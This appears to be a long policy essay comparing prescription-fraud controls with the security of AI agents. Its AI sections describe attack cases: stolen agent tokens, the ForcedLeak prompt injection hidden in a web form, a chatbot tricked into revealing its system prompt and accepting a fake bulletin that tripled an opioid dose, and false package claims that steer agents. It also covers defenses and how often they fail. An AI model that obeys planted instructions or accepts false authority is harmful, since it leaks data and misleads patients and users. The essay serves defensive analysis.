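AI agents have credentials too, mostly tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents instead of a password. In August 2025 Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that a hacker had stolen tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer records. Over about ten days the hacker used the tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores such records, and searched the data for more passwords and keys. Salesforce's systems treated anyone with Drift's tokens as Drift, so the hacker didn't need to fool the chatbot with planted text.

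Cloudflare, an internet services company and one of the victims, reported that it found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen text of customer support cases and replaced them all.

In early 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left its database open to outsiders. The database held about 1.5 million tokens, and anyone who copied one could post as the agent it belonged to. The researchers could also change existing posts. A criminal could have used that access to plant instructions for other agents under a familiar name.

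Attackers can also misuse a trusted address without stealing a credential. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes an attack called ForcedLeak that researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed in September 2025. The researchers hid instructions in a form that potential customers fill in on a company's website. When an employee later asked Salesforce's AI agent to process the form, the agent also followed the hidden instructions and sent customer data to an outside server.

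The server's domain was still on Salesforce's list of trusted domains, although its registration had expired and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. In a similar case in February 2026, West Virginia pharmacies received faxed prescriptions in the name of a Virginia doctor who had retired two months earlier.

A signature would have helped little in the Drift or ForcedLeak cases, because the hacker could use the stolen tokens to act as Drift, and the real agent sent the data in ForcedLeak. The Drift theft is better evidence that criminals want agents' credentials, because it harmed real companies, while ForcedLeak was a demonstration by researchers. But a few cases do not show how often such thefts happen.

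### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

In Magarian's busiest five hours, the group sent 18,500 prescriptions, slightly more than one a second. No doctor could review and sign orders that fast, so even a simple volume alarm would have caught it. If software had held any doctor's controlled-substance orders after the first 30 in an hour, each stolen account could have sent only 150 in five hours, and the group would have needed more than 120 accounts to reach the same total.

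Ohio's state database raises one of its alerts when a single patient uses too many prescribers and pharmacies within a set period (Ohio Board of Pharmacy, 2025), so an invented patient with one prescription would not set it off. Ohio pharmacies, like California's, also report drugs only after supplying them, every 24 hours according to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *2024-2025 Biennial Report*. To stop a burst like Magarian's, software would have to count each doctor's orders before they reach a pharmacy.

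A volume alarm would have done much less against Washington's group. The group's 5,600 known orders averaged about 170 a month, spread over dozens of doctors, or perhaps seven a month each. Any threshold low enough to catch that would also hold up orders from many real doctors. Better identity proofing would have been more useful, such as mailing a letter to the address on a doctor's state license whenever someone opened a prescribing account in that doctor's name.

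For an AI agent, the alarm may have to act without waiting for a person. Cloudflare found that the hacker copied its support cases in just over three minutes, so the data would have been gone by the time an employee had opened an email about unusual activity. Software could pause any unusually large export until someone approves it.

Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If software also limits the number of orders per hour, the most that a thief can send is

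maximum orders = r × min(L, D),

where r is the hourly limit, L is the credential's remaining life in hours and D is the number of hours until someone revokes it.

Suppose someone steals the token that the clinic's refill agent uses to send renewals, and the software allows 60 an hour. If the token lasts 90 days and the clinic discovers the theft after ten days (240 hours), the thief can send 60 × 240 = 14,400 renewals. With a token that expires after an hour, the thief can send at most 60.

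Short-lived tokens limit the damage from theft only if the thief cannot renew them. Many services issue a second, longer-lived token to renew the first, and a thief who takes both can keep renewing. Similarly, someone who controls a doctor's phone number may be able to get new codes as often as the doctor could. Developers can tie a token to a secret key that never leaves the agent's own server, so that a copy is useless elsewhere, but this doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the server.

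A third protection is to require separate approval before a credential can be used with a new recipient. In O'Reilly's example, an agent that pays invoices can pay only registered suppliers. It can approve no more than $50,000 at a time, and a person must approve anything over $10,000. But a limit on each payment is not enough, since 100 invoices for $9,999 each would total almost $1 million. Similarly, one prescription for 90 oxycodone tablets may be unremarkable, but Magarian's thousands of orders showed the fraud.

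The register has to be accurate too. A check for new recipients would not have stopped the ForcedLeak attack, because the lapsed domain was already on the list. Approvals therefore need an expiry date, and software should suspend them whenever a domain's registration lapses or changes hands.

In the refill inbox, the recipient is the pharmacy. A thief who had the medical director's signing token could order 800 milligrams of gabapentin for a patient and send the order to a pharmacy across town with a valid signature. If the clinic required the patient to confirm any new pharmacy, the order would wait for a call to the number already in the patient's record. The thief could still send the wrong dose to the patient's usual pharmacy, which could harm the patient. But this would be much less profitable, because the thief would have to collect the capsules from staff who may know the patient.

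### Data that could settle the dispute

Cases like Magarian's show that credential theft happens and can be very large, but not whether total fraud has risen or fallen. Prosecutors bring the cases they discover and consider worth the effort, so a national conspiracy is much more likely to appear in court records than one altered paper form. Cases could also rise because investigators have become better at finding them.

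Suppose a state starts to require electronic prescriptions, and criminals there obtain the following numbers of tablets in a year. The figures are invented.

| Route | Before | After, if fraud mostly stops | After, if fraud moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged paper | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| False phone and fax orders | 20,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Stolen credentials | 0 | 15,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 120,000 | 50,000 | 130,000 |

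Paper forgery falls by 90% in both outcomes, so supporters of signing could point to the same success. Critics could also point to credential theft in both. The useful measure is how much of the prevented forgery reappears elsewhere:

displacement = rise in fraud by other routes / fall in forged paper.

This is 20,000 / 90,000, or 22%, in the first outcome and 100,000 / 90,000, or 111%, in the second. Anything over 100% means the state is worse off than before.

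Researchers could measure displacement by asking prescribers about a random sample of filled orders. They would need separate figures for paper, phone, fax and electronic orders, from before and after the change, and from similar states that did not change their rules. They would also need contact details that a criminal could not have altered, since otherwise their calls might never reach the prescribers.

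The sample would need to be large. At the rate assumed earlier for forgeries, 200,000 orders would contain only about 100 frauds, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. It may be cheaper for the state to send every prescriber a list of the controlled substances that pharmacies have supplied in their name and ask them to mark any they don't recognize. Some prescribers would not reply, and a dishonest doctor could deny writing a real order, so researchers would still need to check a sample.

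For AI agents, companies would have to report how many harmful actions their agents' credentials made possible, and whether someone had stolen the credential or misled the real agent. For each stolen credential, they would also have to report how long it worked and how much the thief did with it. If the reports didn't separate stolen credentials from misled agents, the Drift theft and ForcedLeak would both count as data leaks from Salesforce accounts, even though shorter-lived tokens might have limited the Drift theft and would have made no difference to ForcedLeak.

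## Whether instructions can be separated from the information an agent must read

An electronic prescription has separate fields for the drug, the dose and the quantity, and a licensed author whose registration someone can check. A pharmacy can reject an order in any other form without much trouble, because the doctor can resend it properly. An AI agent that rejected everything except signed forms would be useless for most of the work people give it, because they want it to read ordinary emails and web pages, often written by strangers, and act on what it learns.

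The main objection to using pharmacies as a model for agents is that the law and the prescription form already separate a pharmacist's orders from other information, while an agent has to do the separating itself. The objection is largely right, though it overstates how well the form works in pharmacies. A harder problem is that a false fact can mislead an agent as easily as a false order can, and checking who may give orders doesn't catch false facts.

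### Notes on electronic prescriptions

Electronic prescriptions can include a free-text note to the pharmacist. The note is meant for information that has no field of its own, but doctors often use it for information that does. ECRI's *Time to Rethink the Use of Free-Text Notes in E-Prescriptions?* (2016) reports on a study by Dhavle and colleagues, who randomly sampled 26,341 prescriptions with notes from one week in 2013. In 66.1% of them, the note contained information that belonged in a standard field, and in another 5% it contained irrelevant information.

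A misplaced detail does little harm if it agrees with the fields, but researchers who reviewed 2,914 electronic prescriptions with free text found contradictions in 16.1%. They judged that 83.8% of the contradictions could harm the patient, and that 16.8% could lead to a hospital admission or death. A digital signature doesn't help, because the real doctor wrote both versions. The pharmacist has to notice the conflict and call the doctor.

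Even the standard fields contain ordinary prose. *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* explains that most directions to patients are sent as free text, although the technical standard also has a coded format. Doctors can write "Take one capsule once every day" in many ways, some ambiguous. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* reports that mistakes in the directions were the most common electronic prescribing errors pharmacists had to correct.

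Some doctors also use the note on a new prescription to cancel an old one, instead of sending a CancelRx message, and a pharmacist who doesn't expect a cancellation there may miss it. A pharmacy therefore can't tell instructions from background just by whether they appear in a field or a note.

But nearly all of this text comes from prescribers and their staff, so the pharmacist has to work out what an authorized person meant. An agent has to do that too, but it may also be reading text a stranger wrote to deceive it. The research on notes shows that fixed fields don't fully separate orders from information, but it doesn't show that pharmacists could cope with notes from strangers.

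### The false bulletin

The security firm Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026, shortly after Utah's renewal pilot began. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* reports that the researchers first got the chatbot to recite parts of its system prompt and learned that its medical knowledge stopped in June 2024. They then invented a medical authority and gave the chatbot a bulletin of "new guidance" from after that date. The chatbot could not contradict the bulletin from memory, and it accepted the tripled dose of OxyContin.

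According to Axios, the same method also got the chatbot to accept false claims that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines and had reclassified methamphetamine as an "unrestricted therapeutic". Mindgard says it reported the flaws to Doctronic's support team on January 23 and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. It wrote again on January 27 to say that the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed that request too.

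Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied that the text "doesn't authorize a prescription". He told MedCity News that the change affected only one user's session and that the Utah system has a different structure. It identifies the medicine from the patient's records, can renew only what someone has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. It can't renew controlled substances or change a dose. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

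Pavelle's reply is convincing about orders, because the dose the chatbot names matters little if no software turns its words into a prescription. It is less convincing about information that people read. Axios points out that a malicious user could influence the chatbot's medical summaries, and outside Utah, the licensed physician who reviews each prescription before it goes out might rely on such a summary. Doctronic excludes OxyContin everywhere, but a false fact about a blood-pressure drug could still reach a doctor this way.

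The bulletin contained no order for the chatbot to obey. Someone who checked only whether the user was entitled to give instructions would have found nothing wrong, since users may ask a medical chatbot about doses. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes protection against false orders ("instruction integrity") from protection against manipulated reasoning ("judgment integrity"), and argues that a secure agent needs both.

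### Utah's answer

Utah's pilot avoids much of the problem by making each renewal resemble a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the AI to renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it, but not to start a new medicine, change a treatment or handle controlled or addictive drugs. The list of permitted drugs also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Healthesystems explains that pharmacists can see that a renewal came from the AI and may refer it to a Doctronic physician.

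About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious harm. Where the AI and the supervising doctors had disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. These early results are good, but they are weak evidence of how safe the AI would be on its own, because doctors were still authorizing every renewal and could have caught the worst mistakes. The office said it did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

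By September the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Even 600 renewals without a serious incident would not rule out a rate of one serious incident in every 200 renewals. Utah has nonetheless expanded the experiment to three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

Fixed fields also depend on the facts entered in them. Doctronic asks patients to photograph the label of their last prescription, according to Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026). The AI can also consult a record of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. In a memo of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) said such a record may lack information such as laboratory results, diagnoses and notes from recent visits. If a doctor stopped a drug last week, the dispensing record may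 still show it as active. A renewal would then match the record exactly but conflict with the doctor's decision, even though no one had lied.

The office considered requiring access to each patient's full health record. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage such access, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list.

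For blood thinners such as apixaban, the office proposed that the AI ask about unusual bruising, other signs of bleeding and planned surgery before each renewal. Any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. This is a sensible way to use unverified text because the patient's answer can stop an automatic renewal but can't raise a dose or add a drug. A false "no" could still lead to a dangerous renewal, although the patient who gave it is the person most likely to be harmed.

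### Who may state a fact

Some agents have to rely on facts supplied by strangers because their task is to compare those facts. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied agents that choose between competing products. In their example, a programming agent has to install a package (ready-made software) and finds two candidates, connreef and poolwarden. Connreef has a version fourteen months newer and 69 times as many weekly downloads. But the agent installs poolwarden, whose description includes the false claim that connreef is no longer being developed and that poolwarden is its successor.

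The sentence contains no instruction, and its author published it openly under a real account. Louck and colleagues examined twelve published defenses and concluded that none could distinguish it from ordinary marketing. Defenses that track where text came from, such as CaMeL, accept it because the user sent the agent to that catalog. Defenses that measure how much a text influenced the decision also fail to distinguish it, because product descriptions are supposed to influence the decision. The agent's action also passes a check on whether it serves the user's goal, since the user wanted a package and got one.

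The attack worked in all 72 test cases without a signature and in 69 of 72 with one. In half of the signed cases, the model's output cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved who had published the package, but not that the publisher knew, or was entitled to announce, what had happened to a competitor.

Louck and colleagues therefore check whether the speaker has "standing" to make the claim. Suppose a speaker s makes a claim about a subject u, on a matter p such as whether a package is still maintained. The claim is admissible if

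s = u, or s ∈ Authority(p),

where Authority(p) is the set of people or bodies that the platform has put in charge of that matter. Poolwarden's publisher may describe poolwarden, but it doesn't own connreef, and the platform hasn't given it authority over other publishers' packages. Software can reject the claim without finding out whether connreef's development has really stopped.

A language model searches each description for claims about competitors. If it finds one, software removes that sentence and the agent chooses again. In the main comparison, this stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded and changed none of the 348 honest choices. On thirteen other models, the attack worked in 50.7% of decisions, ranging from none of 24 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 for Mistral Nemo. When the researchers removed the false sentence, about a tenth of the attacks that had succeeded still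 worked.

When software presented each description to the model as a quotation from its publisher, the attack still worked in all 72 cases. The model attributed the description to the publisher, then reasoned as if it were true. A warning that nobody had checked publishers' statements reduced the successes to 51.

The researchers also told an automated attacker how the check worked. Most of the wording it produced got past the check by being vague, but it was so vague that it changed only 1.7% of decisions.

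The check doesn't stop a publisher from lying about its own package, because everyone has standing to describe themselves. It would also remove a true warning that someone else's package is dangerous, unless the platform had given the warning's author authority over security warnings. The search for claims is also unreliable in individual cases. Two models each flagged about 1% of honest pairs of descriptions, but agreed on only two of the eight pairs that either flagged.

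Louck and colleagues did not test medical claims, but the rule would fit Doctronic's false bulletin well. The speaker was the user who pasted in the bulletin, whatever authority it named, and a user has no authority over the standard dose of oxycodone. Software could accept that dose only from the approved label or a drug database. In the refill inbox, a patient could report that her tablets make her faint, a laboratory could report her kidney function, and her doctor could set the dose. Someone would have to list who has authority over what and decide disputed cases, such as a patient who reports a laboratory result from memory.

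### Letting outside text fill in the details

A less demanding approach is to let outside text supply details while the user decides what to do and to whom. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice may supply the amount. If it also contains a request to pay account C instead, the agent should ignore that, because the recipient is for the user to choose. Let K be the information from the user and the agent's operator, and G everything the agent reads elsewhere. An action is admissible if

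K permits its operation and target, and K ∪ G supports its details.

PROVISO is a small neural network that learns to make this decision from examples with known outcomes. Before the agent acts, the network compares the proposed action with an alternative, which may be a refusal or another way of doing the task, and picks the one with the higher predicted value. On AgentDojo, attackers achieved their goal in 0.28% of attacked runs, and the agent completed 85.4% of its tasks under attack, more than with any of six other defenses. On a benchmark of individual tool calls, PROVISO missed one unsafe call and blocked five harmless ones.

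The AgentDojo result is weaker evidence for separating sources than it appears. In that test, the network received outside text unlabeled, mixed into the record of each possible course of action. Yan and colleagues also trained the network separately for each benchmark and did not test attacks designed to beat it. For AgentDojo, the system had to try both courses of action in a copy of the environment before choosing, which a clinic could do only if it had a realistic copy of its own systems.

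In a more direct test, a payment task, the notes and records that the agent read disagreed with the user's authorized invoice in a quarter of the cases. PROVISO made unsafe transfers in under 0.4% of cases and scored 88.5% for usefulness. When the researchers stopped the network from going back to its sources after a first comparison, usefulness fell to 78.5%, with the largest drop where the sources conflicted.

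None of this protects against a false detail. If the invoice shows the wrong amount, G supports that amount and the payment is admissible. The same rule would be dangerous in a clinic if the dose counted as a detail an email could supply.

### Checking every field

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system called CXI, in which the operator decides in advance which sources may fill each field in every tool. CXI protects any field that can change the outcome, such as a recipient or an approval. Outside text can fill a protected field only through a "typed release", a value in a narrow format that trusted code has checked and cleared for that one field. The agent may copy other outside text into a comment, where it cannot authorize anything.

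For example, a log of a failed software test can supply the name of the faulty file, but the word "approved" in that log doesn't count as approval of the repair. A valid format reveals little about what something like a block of program code will do, so separate software works out the exact change and checks whether it is allowed. CXI also checks whether the agent may act at that moment, so planted text can't make the agent repeat a permitted action ten times.

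Checking a form's format is not enough to block unauthorized actions. Santos-Grueiro tested a version that checked only the names and types of the fields, and it let unauthorized actions through in all 192 test cases, while the full system let none through.

In 400 attempts at programming tasks, no unauthorized action got through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 of the other attempts the software could not read the agent's output, in 61 the proposed change had no authorization, and in 35 the agent acted but didn't solve the task. A 58% success rate may be acceptable for a programmer who can try again, but it is less acceptable when a patient has run out of tablets.

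Writing the list of fields is also a lot of work. Santos-Grueiro's rules covered 149 fields, and an audit recorded 18 problems, half of them serious. One kind of mistake was treating text that could change the outcome as harmless data. The audit found no reason to block the use of these rules, but Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that rules written by others would need their own review.

CXI's comments are much like the notes on electronic prescriptions. If a clinic's agent copies a patient's words into a note, the words can't change the dose in the form. But if the pharmacy has its own agent, that agent will read the note and could be fooled by it. Santos-Grueiro requires each new agent to treat copied text as untrusted again. That also works only if the pharmacy's software can tell which words were copied.

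The system doesn't check whether a value is true. An email with a false kidney result could pass if the clinic allowed emails to fill that field and the number was in a plausible range. To prevent this, the clinic would have to accept kidney results only from the laboratory, which is a rule about who may state a fact.

### How much attention models pay to labels

These systems all put a check outside the agent's model. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, give a reason for this. They built 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose a tool and fill in its details. They then added a sentence to the agent's input and changed only its source label, from trusted to untrusted.

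Changing the label changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases when the sentence conflicted with the correct choice, and in 1.7% when the sentence supported that choice. Measured in log-odds, a conflicting sentence labeled as coming from an untrusted source pushed the models away from the correct choice about half as strongly as the same sentence labeled as coming from a trusted source. If the models had followed the labels fully, the untrusted sentence would have had no effect.

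Information that an agent appears to ignore can still change its decision when better evidence is missing. In one task, a user had allowed two bags on a flight, but an old note recorded a preference for four. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, correctly chose two. When Liao and colleagues deleted the user's statement, it chose four, and when they deleted the old note as well, it went back to two. They saw this pattern in 2.4% of their comparisons. A clinic's agent might similarly ignore the dose in an email while it has the patient's complete record, but use that dose if the record fails to load.

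Across five open models, an explicit policy on what each source could decide reduced errors from untrusted conflicting sentences from 14.9% to 9.5%. It cut the error rate of Mistral's model from 20.8% to 2.7% but did not help DeepSeek's. These models are much weaker than the best current ones, and the tasks deliberately mixed good and bad evidence, so the rates can't be used to predict how often a new agent would fail at work. The labels were also only text in the prompt.

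People, too, found the policy hard to apply. Three outside annotators judged whether each piece of evidence was allowed to determine a particular choice, and their agreed answers matched the researchers' labels 78.9% of the time. A clinic can expect similar disagreements when it decides which parts of a record or an email may determine a dose.

### Which tasks resemble a prescription

Tasks differ in how much of the decision has to come from outside text. The table lists them from most to least like filling a prescription.

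| Task | What outside text has to supply | What the operator can fix beforehand | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a medicine at the recorded dose | Who is asking, and for which medicine | Drug, dose and pharmacy, from the record | The record is wrong or out of date |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | The amount and the invoice number | Registered suppliers, their accounts and a maximum | A false amount below the maximum |
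| Repair software after a bug report | A description of the fault | Which files may change, and which tests must pass | A harmful change that passes the tests |
| Choose a product | Most of the facts behind the choice | The budget, and who may make which claims | Sellers' lies about their own products |
| Carry out the instructions in a document | The actions themselves | Which tools the agent has | Anything those tools allow |

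Pharmacy practice transfers well to renewals and invoices, because the operator can reduce outside text to a few values and check each one against a record. It is still useful for software repairs, though testing every effect of a change is harder than comparing two doses. When an agent chooses a product, it helps to limit who may make which claims, but the agent still has to judge some of the evidence. The last task can resemble a prescription only if the user first says which actions the agent may take at the document's request.

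One job can include several of these tasks. Most of the forty messages in the refill inbox are ordinary renewals, but the email about gabapentin is closer to the last row because it would itself determine the dose and the pharmacy. Developers can split a harder task like this so that the agent can read anything but must enter its conclusion in a short form before anything happens. A person or program then has only a few fields to check, though false information may have influenced what the agent entered.

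### What would justify giving outside text more influence

Better evidence would come from tests in which an agent must use one part of a document and disregard another. A patient's email might contain a true report of dizziness and a false claim about the maximum dose. An agent that ignored the whole email would miss the dizziness, and one that believed all of it would get the dose wrong. Researchers should label the entire email as coming from the patient, as real software would have to. They should also let attackers revise the false claim after each failure, as Chen and colleagues did with planted instructions.

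The rules need testing as well as the software, because few clinics will be able to use a system if only its inventor can write rules that work. Researchers could ask people who have not seen the attacks to decide which sources may fill each field, then measure how often attacks get through and how many tasks the agent completes.

The tests also have to be large. If researchers see no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

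3 / n

at the usual 95% confidence level. In the programming tests of CXI, 266 authorized changes went ahead without an unauthorized one, so the true rate for similar cases could be as high as 1.1%. To show that it was below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 such actions without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like the ones they had tried.

Utah could provide some of this evidence from its own pilot by examining why the AI left more than 1,700 requests uncompleted. If most of those patients wanted a drug that wasn't on the list, the state might consider a longer list, but that wouldn't help if they had explained something that the form had no place for. The state could also replay old requests with the patients' names removed and false statements added to their messages, then compare the AI's decisions with the original ones. A false statement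 should sometimes lead the AI to send a request to a doctor, but never to approve one.

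## Whether these practices work without compulsion and liability

Pharmacists have legal as well as practical reasons to check prescriptions. A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription can lose a license or go to prison, and so can the doctor who signed it. People who build or run AI agents rarely face such direct penalties. Some people expect open standards and pressure from customers to make agents' instructions trustworthy anyway. Others think that senders won't take the trouble to sign instructions until recipients refuse unsigned ones.

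Electronic prescribing of controlled substances is a useful test of these views, because US doctors could adopt it for years before any state required it.

### How electronic prescribing spread

The DEA allowed electronic prescriptions for controlled substances in 2010, but software suppliers did not support them until 2013 (Everson, Cheng and colleagues, 2020, *Association of Electronic Prescribing of Controlled Substances With Opioid Prescribing Rates*). In 2014, only about 1.4% of US providers had the equipment to send them.

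In 2012, New York passed I-STOP, a law that would make electronic prescribing compulsory. The state delayed enforcement until March 2016 because software certification was running late, as Health Data Management's *E-Prescribing of Controlled Substances Legal Nationwide* explains. A year before the new March 27 deadline, fewer than 2% of New York's providers were ready. Two days before it, 47% were, compared with 8% nationally, according to Surescripts' *iSTOP Legislation in New York Drove 28 Percent Increase* (2016). Surescripts, which runs the main US network for electronic prescriptions, counted more than 48,000 equipped providers in the state, roughly 10,000 of whom had joined since March 1.

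By then 95% of New York's pharmacies could receive these orders, so pharmacies were not holding doctors back. Doctors had to update their software, prove their identity and get used to a two-factor check, while much of the benefit of fewer forgeries went to other people.

Everson and colleagues calculated that 27% of opioid prescribing nationally was electronic by 2018, with 85% in New York and 9% in Nevada. They also compared states by their laws at the end of that year.

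| State law at the end of 2018 | Average rise in the electronic share since 2013 |
|---|---|
| Mandate in force | 69.4 percentage points |
| Mandate passed but not yet in force | 21.0 points |
| No mandate | 23.6 points |

States whose mandates had not yet taken effect were no further ahead in electronic prescribing than states without a mandate. Doctors seem to have responded more to the deadline than to the passage of the law. The states with mandates may also have already been keener on electronic prescribing, but that would not explain why so many New York doctors signed up in the last few weeks before the deadline.

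Some doctors adopted electronic prescribing of controlled substances (EPCS) voluntarily. Among physicians who prescribe controlled substances, the share using EPCS rose by 12 percentage points between 2017 and 2019, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology. In community health centers it rose from 26% to 61%. Without mandates, electronic prescribing might still have become normal, but much later.

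### The mandates and their gaps

*Don't Panic Over Mandated E-Prescribing of Controlled Substances Laws* (Jameson, 2020) reports that twelve states had electronic prescribing mandates in force in August 2020 and thirteen more were due to follow in 2021. A 2022 survey by NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards, counted at least 27 states and jurisdictions that required electronic prescribing in some form. Their rules on exemptions and enforcement vary widely.

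South Carolina has required electronic prescriptions for all controlled substances since January 2021, according to the South Carolina Department of Public Health's *2025 PMP Annual Report* (2026). Kansas requires them only for controlled substances containing an opioid, while Iowa's law covers every prescription and includes penalties, according to MDToolbox's *E-Prescribing Mandate State Laws*. Florida's rule applies only to prescribers who have an electronic record system, and an analysis for the Florida Legislature lists eight exemptions for those prescribers.

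There is also a federal rule for Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. CMS (2026) requires each prescriber to send at least 70% of qualifying controlled-substance prescriptions electronically:

electronic prescriptions / all qualifying prescriptions ≥ 0.70.

A doctor who writes 1,000 a year can therefore still write 300 on paper. The rule exempts prescribers who write 100 or fewer a year and those in a disaster area. Others can apply for a waiver if something beyond their control stopped them from complying. Prescriptions for residents of long-term care homes will not count until 2028.

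The penalty for missing the 70% threshold is a letter. CMS may also consider a final finding of non-compliance when it looks for fraud or waste, and if it finds evidence of either, the doctor could be referred to the police or lose billing rights. Under CMS's published schedule, a doctor who used paper throughout 2026 would get the letter in September 2027.

Most of these rules put the duty on the prescriber and don't tell the pharmacy to refuse paper prescriptions. According to NCPA, a think tank, New York pharmacies had to keep accepting them after the mandate because they could not know whether a doctor had a waiver or a broken computer.

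### Overdoses and prescriptions after the mandates

The most encouraging result comes from New York. William Paterson University's *Can Electronic Prescribing Mandates Reduce Opioid-Related Overdoses?* (2021) describes a study by Rahi Abouk, an economist there, and David Powell of the RAND Corporation. They compared New York with 12 states in the Northeast and Midwest, using a method called difference in differences:

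effect = (New York after − New York before) − (other states after − other states before).

Abouk and Powell estimated what would have happened in New York without the mandate. They found that, with the mandate, the rate of overdoses involving natural and semi-synthetic opioids, such as morphine and oxycodone, fell by about 22% relative to the other states. The supply of opioids fell by 6%. Overdoses from heroin and illicit synthetic opioids did not rise or fall by a comparable amount, so there was no sign that people had switched to street drugs in large numbers.

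The estimated effect of the mandate also includes the effect of anything else that changed in New York at about the same time but not in the other states. In July 2016, less than four months after the mandate began, New York limited a patient's first opioid prescription for short-term pain to a seven-day supply. That limit could have reduced both opioid supply and overdoses even if every doctor had kept writing prescriptions on paper.

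Everson and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion from all 50 states and the District of Columbia. They used data from 2010 to 2018 and measured how much doctors used electronic prescribing, whether or not a law required it. In simplified form, their model was

opioid prescriptions = state effect + year effect + b × electronic share + other factors.

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for national trends, such as the fall in opioid prescribing from 78 prescriptions per 100 people in 2013 to 53 in 2018. With both effects in the model, each rise of 10 percentage points in the electronic share was associated with 2.0 more opioid prescriptions per 100 people (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.8) and a 0.8% increase in the total amount of opioid.

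Everson and colleagues suggest that electronic prescribing may make opioids easier to order, since doctors can order them in much the same way as other drugs. The average prescription did contain slightly less opioid, perhaps because the software suggested a standard dose. But state averages can't show what individual doctors did, and an unmeasured change in a state could have affected both figures. The study is better evidence against a large national fall in prescribing than for an increase.

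ONC also studied New York, and *The Marriage of Technology and Policy* reports that prescribers wrote fewer opioid prescriptions for Medicare patients after the I-STOP mandates. It credits electronic prescribing together with the duty to check the state's prescription database, which took effect in 2013. The database check could reduce prescribing without any help from the signature, for example when a doctor sees that a patient already has oxycodone from someone else and stops prescribing.

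Other research adds little. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids* (Guilcher, Cimino and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 publications, only one of which had evidence from primary care. The largest effect it lists after a mandate is from one New York emergency department, where opioid prescriptions fell 53%, from 1,366 to 642. Everson and colleagues point out that this study had no comparison group, although prescribing was falling across the country.

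### Patients who cross a state line

A mandate may also move demand to the next state. Liu and Kyung (2023), in *The Negative Spillover Effect of Electronic Prescribing for Controlled Substances*, studied US counties that had no mandate but bordered a state that did. In the 2026 journal version, they matched 129 such counties with 864 similar ones away from any mandate. After the neighboring state's mandate began, opioid dispensing in the border counties rose 7.56% relative to the others. Dispensing also rose one county further from the border, but there was no statistically significant effect one county beyond that. This pattern is consistent with people driving across the border but not wanting to drive far.

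They estimate that mandates led to about 3.11 million fewer opioid prescriptions a year where they applied and 3.76 million more next door. By the measure of displacement used earlier for fraud, that is

3.76 / 3.11 = 121%,

so the mandates would have achieved nothing nationally. These totals look doubtful. If a rise of 7.56% added 3.76 million prescriptions, the border counties must have been filling about 50 million a year beforehand. At the national rate for 2013, that is enough for more than 60 million people, yet the original sample had fewer than 200 border counties. Liu and Kyung used a separate model for the totals, which may explain some of the gap, but the local border effect is easier to believe than the national sum.

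Prescription databases have had similar effects without any change in how doctors sign. *Geographic Spillover Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)* (2021) reports that these databases reduced opioid sales in the states that introduced them and raised sales just across the border. Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, found that long-term users also switched to heroin, and that the extra heroin overdoses offset the reduction in harm from prescription opioids. People who cross a border to see another doctor may be avoiding a check of their history rather than a check of a signature.

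### The missing count of forgeries

None of these studies counts forged or stolen prescriptions. They measure all opioid prescriptions, most of which are genuine, or overdoses, which have many causes.

A rough calculation suggests that stopping forgery explains less than half of the fall in New York's overdoses. Surescripts cites surveys from 2007 and 2008 in which fraud or forgery of paper prescriptions accounted for between 3% and 9% of diverted drugs, meaning drugs that reach people who misuse them. If the mandate had stopped all of that, forgers had found no other route, and overdoses had fallen in proportion, the fall would have been at most 9%, not 22%. Forgery could matter more if the people who used forged prescriptions were at unusually high risk. But Everson and colleagues also think this kind of fraud is probably a small part of all prescribing.

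The mandates are good evidence that compulsion gets doctors to sign electronically, but they are weak evidence of how much fraud the signatures prevent. States that number their prescription forms could help by publishing how many lost or stolen forms prescribers reported, and how many forgeries pharmacies reported, for several years before and after a mandate. Those counts would miss undetected forgeries, but they would measure fraud more directly than the rate of electronic signing does.

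### Registers, licenses and prosecutions

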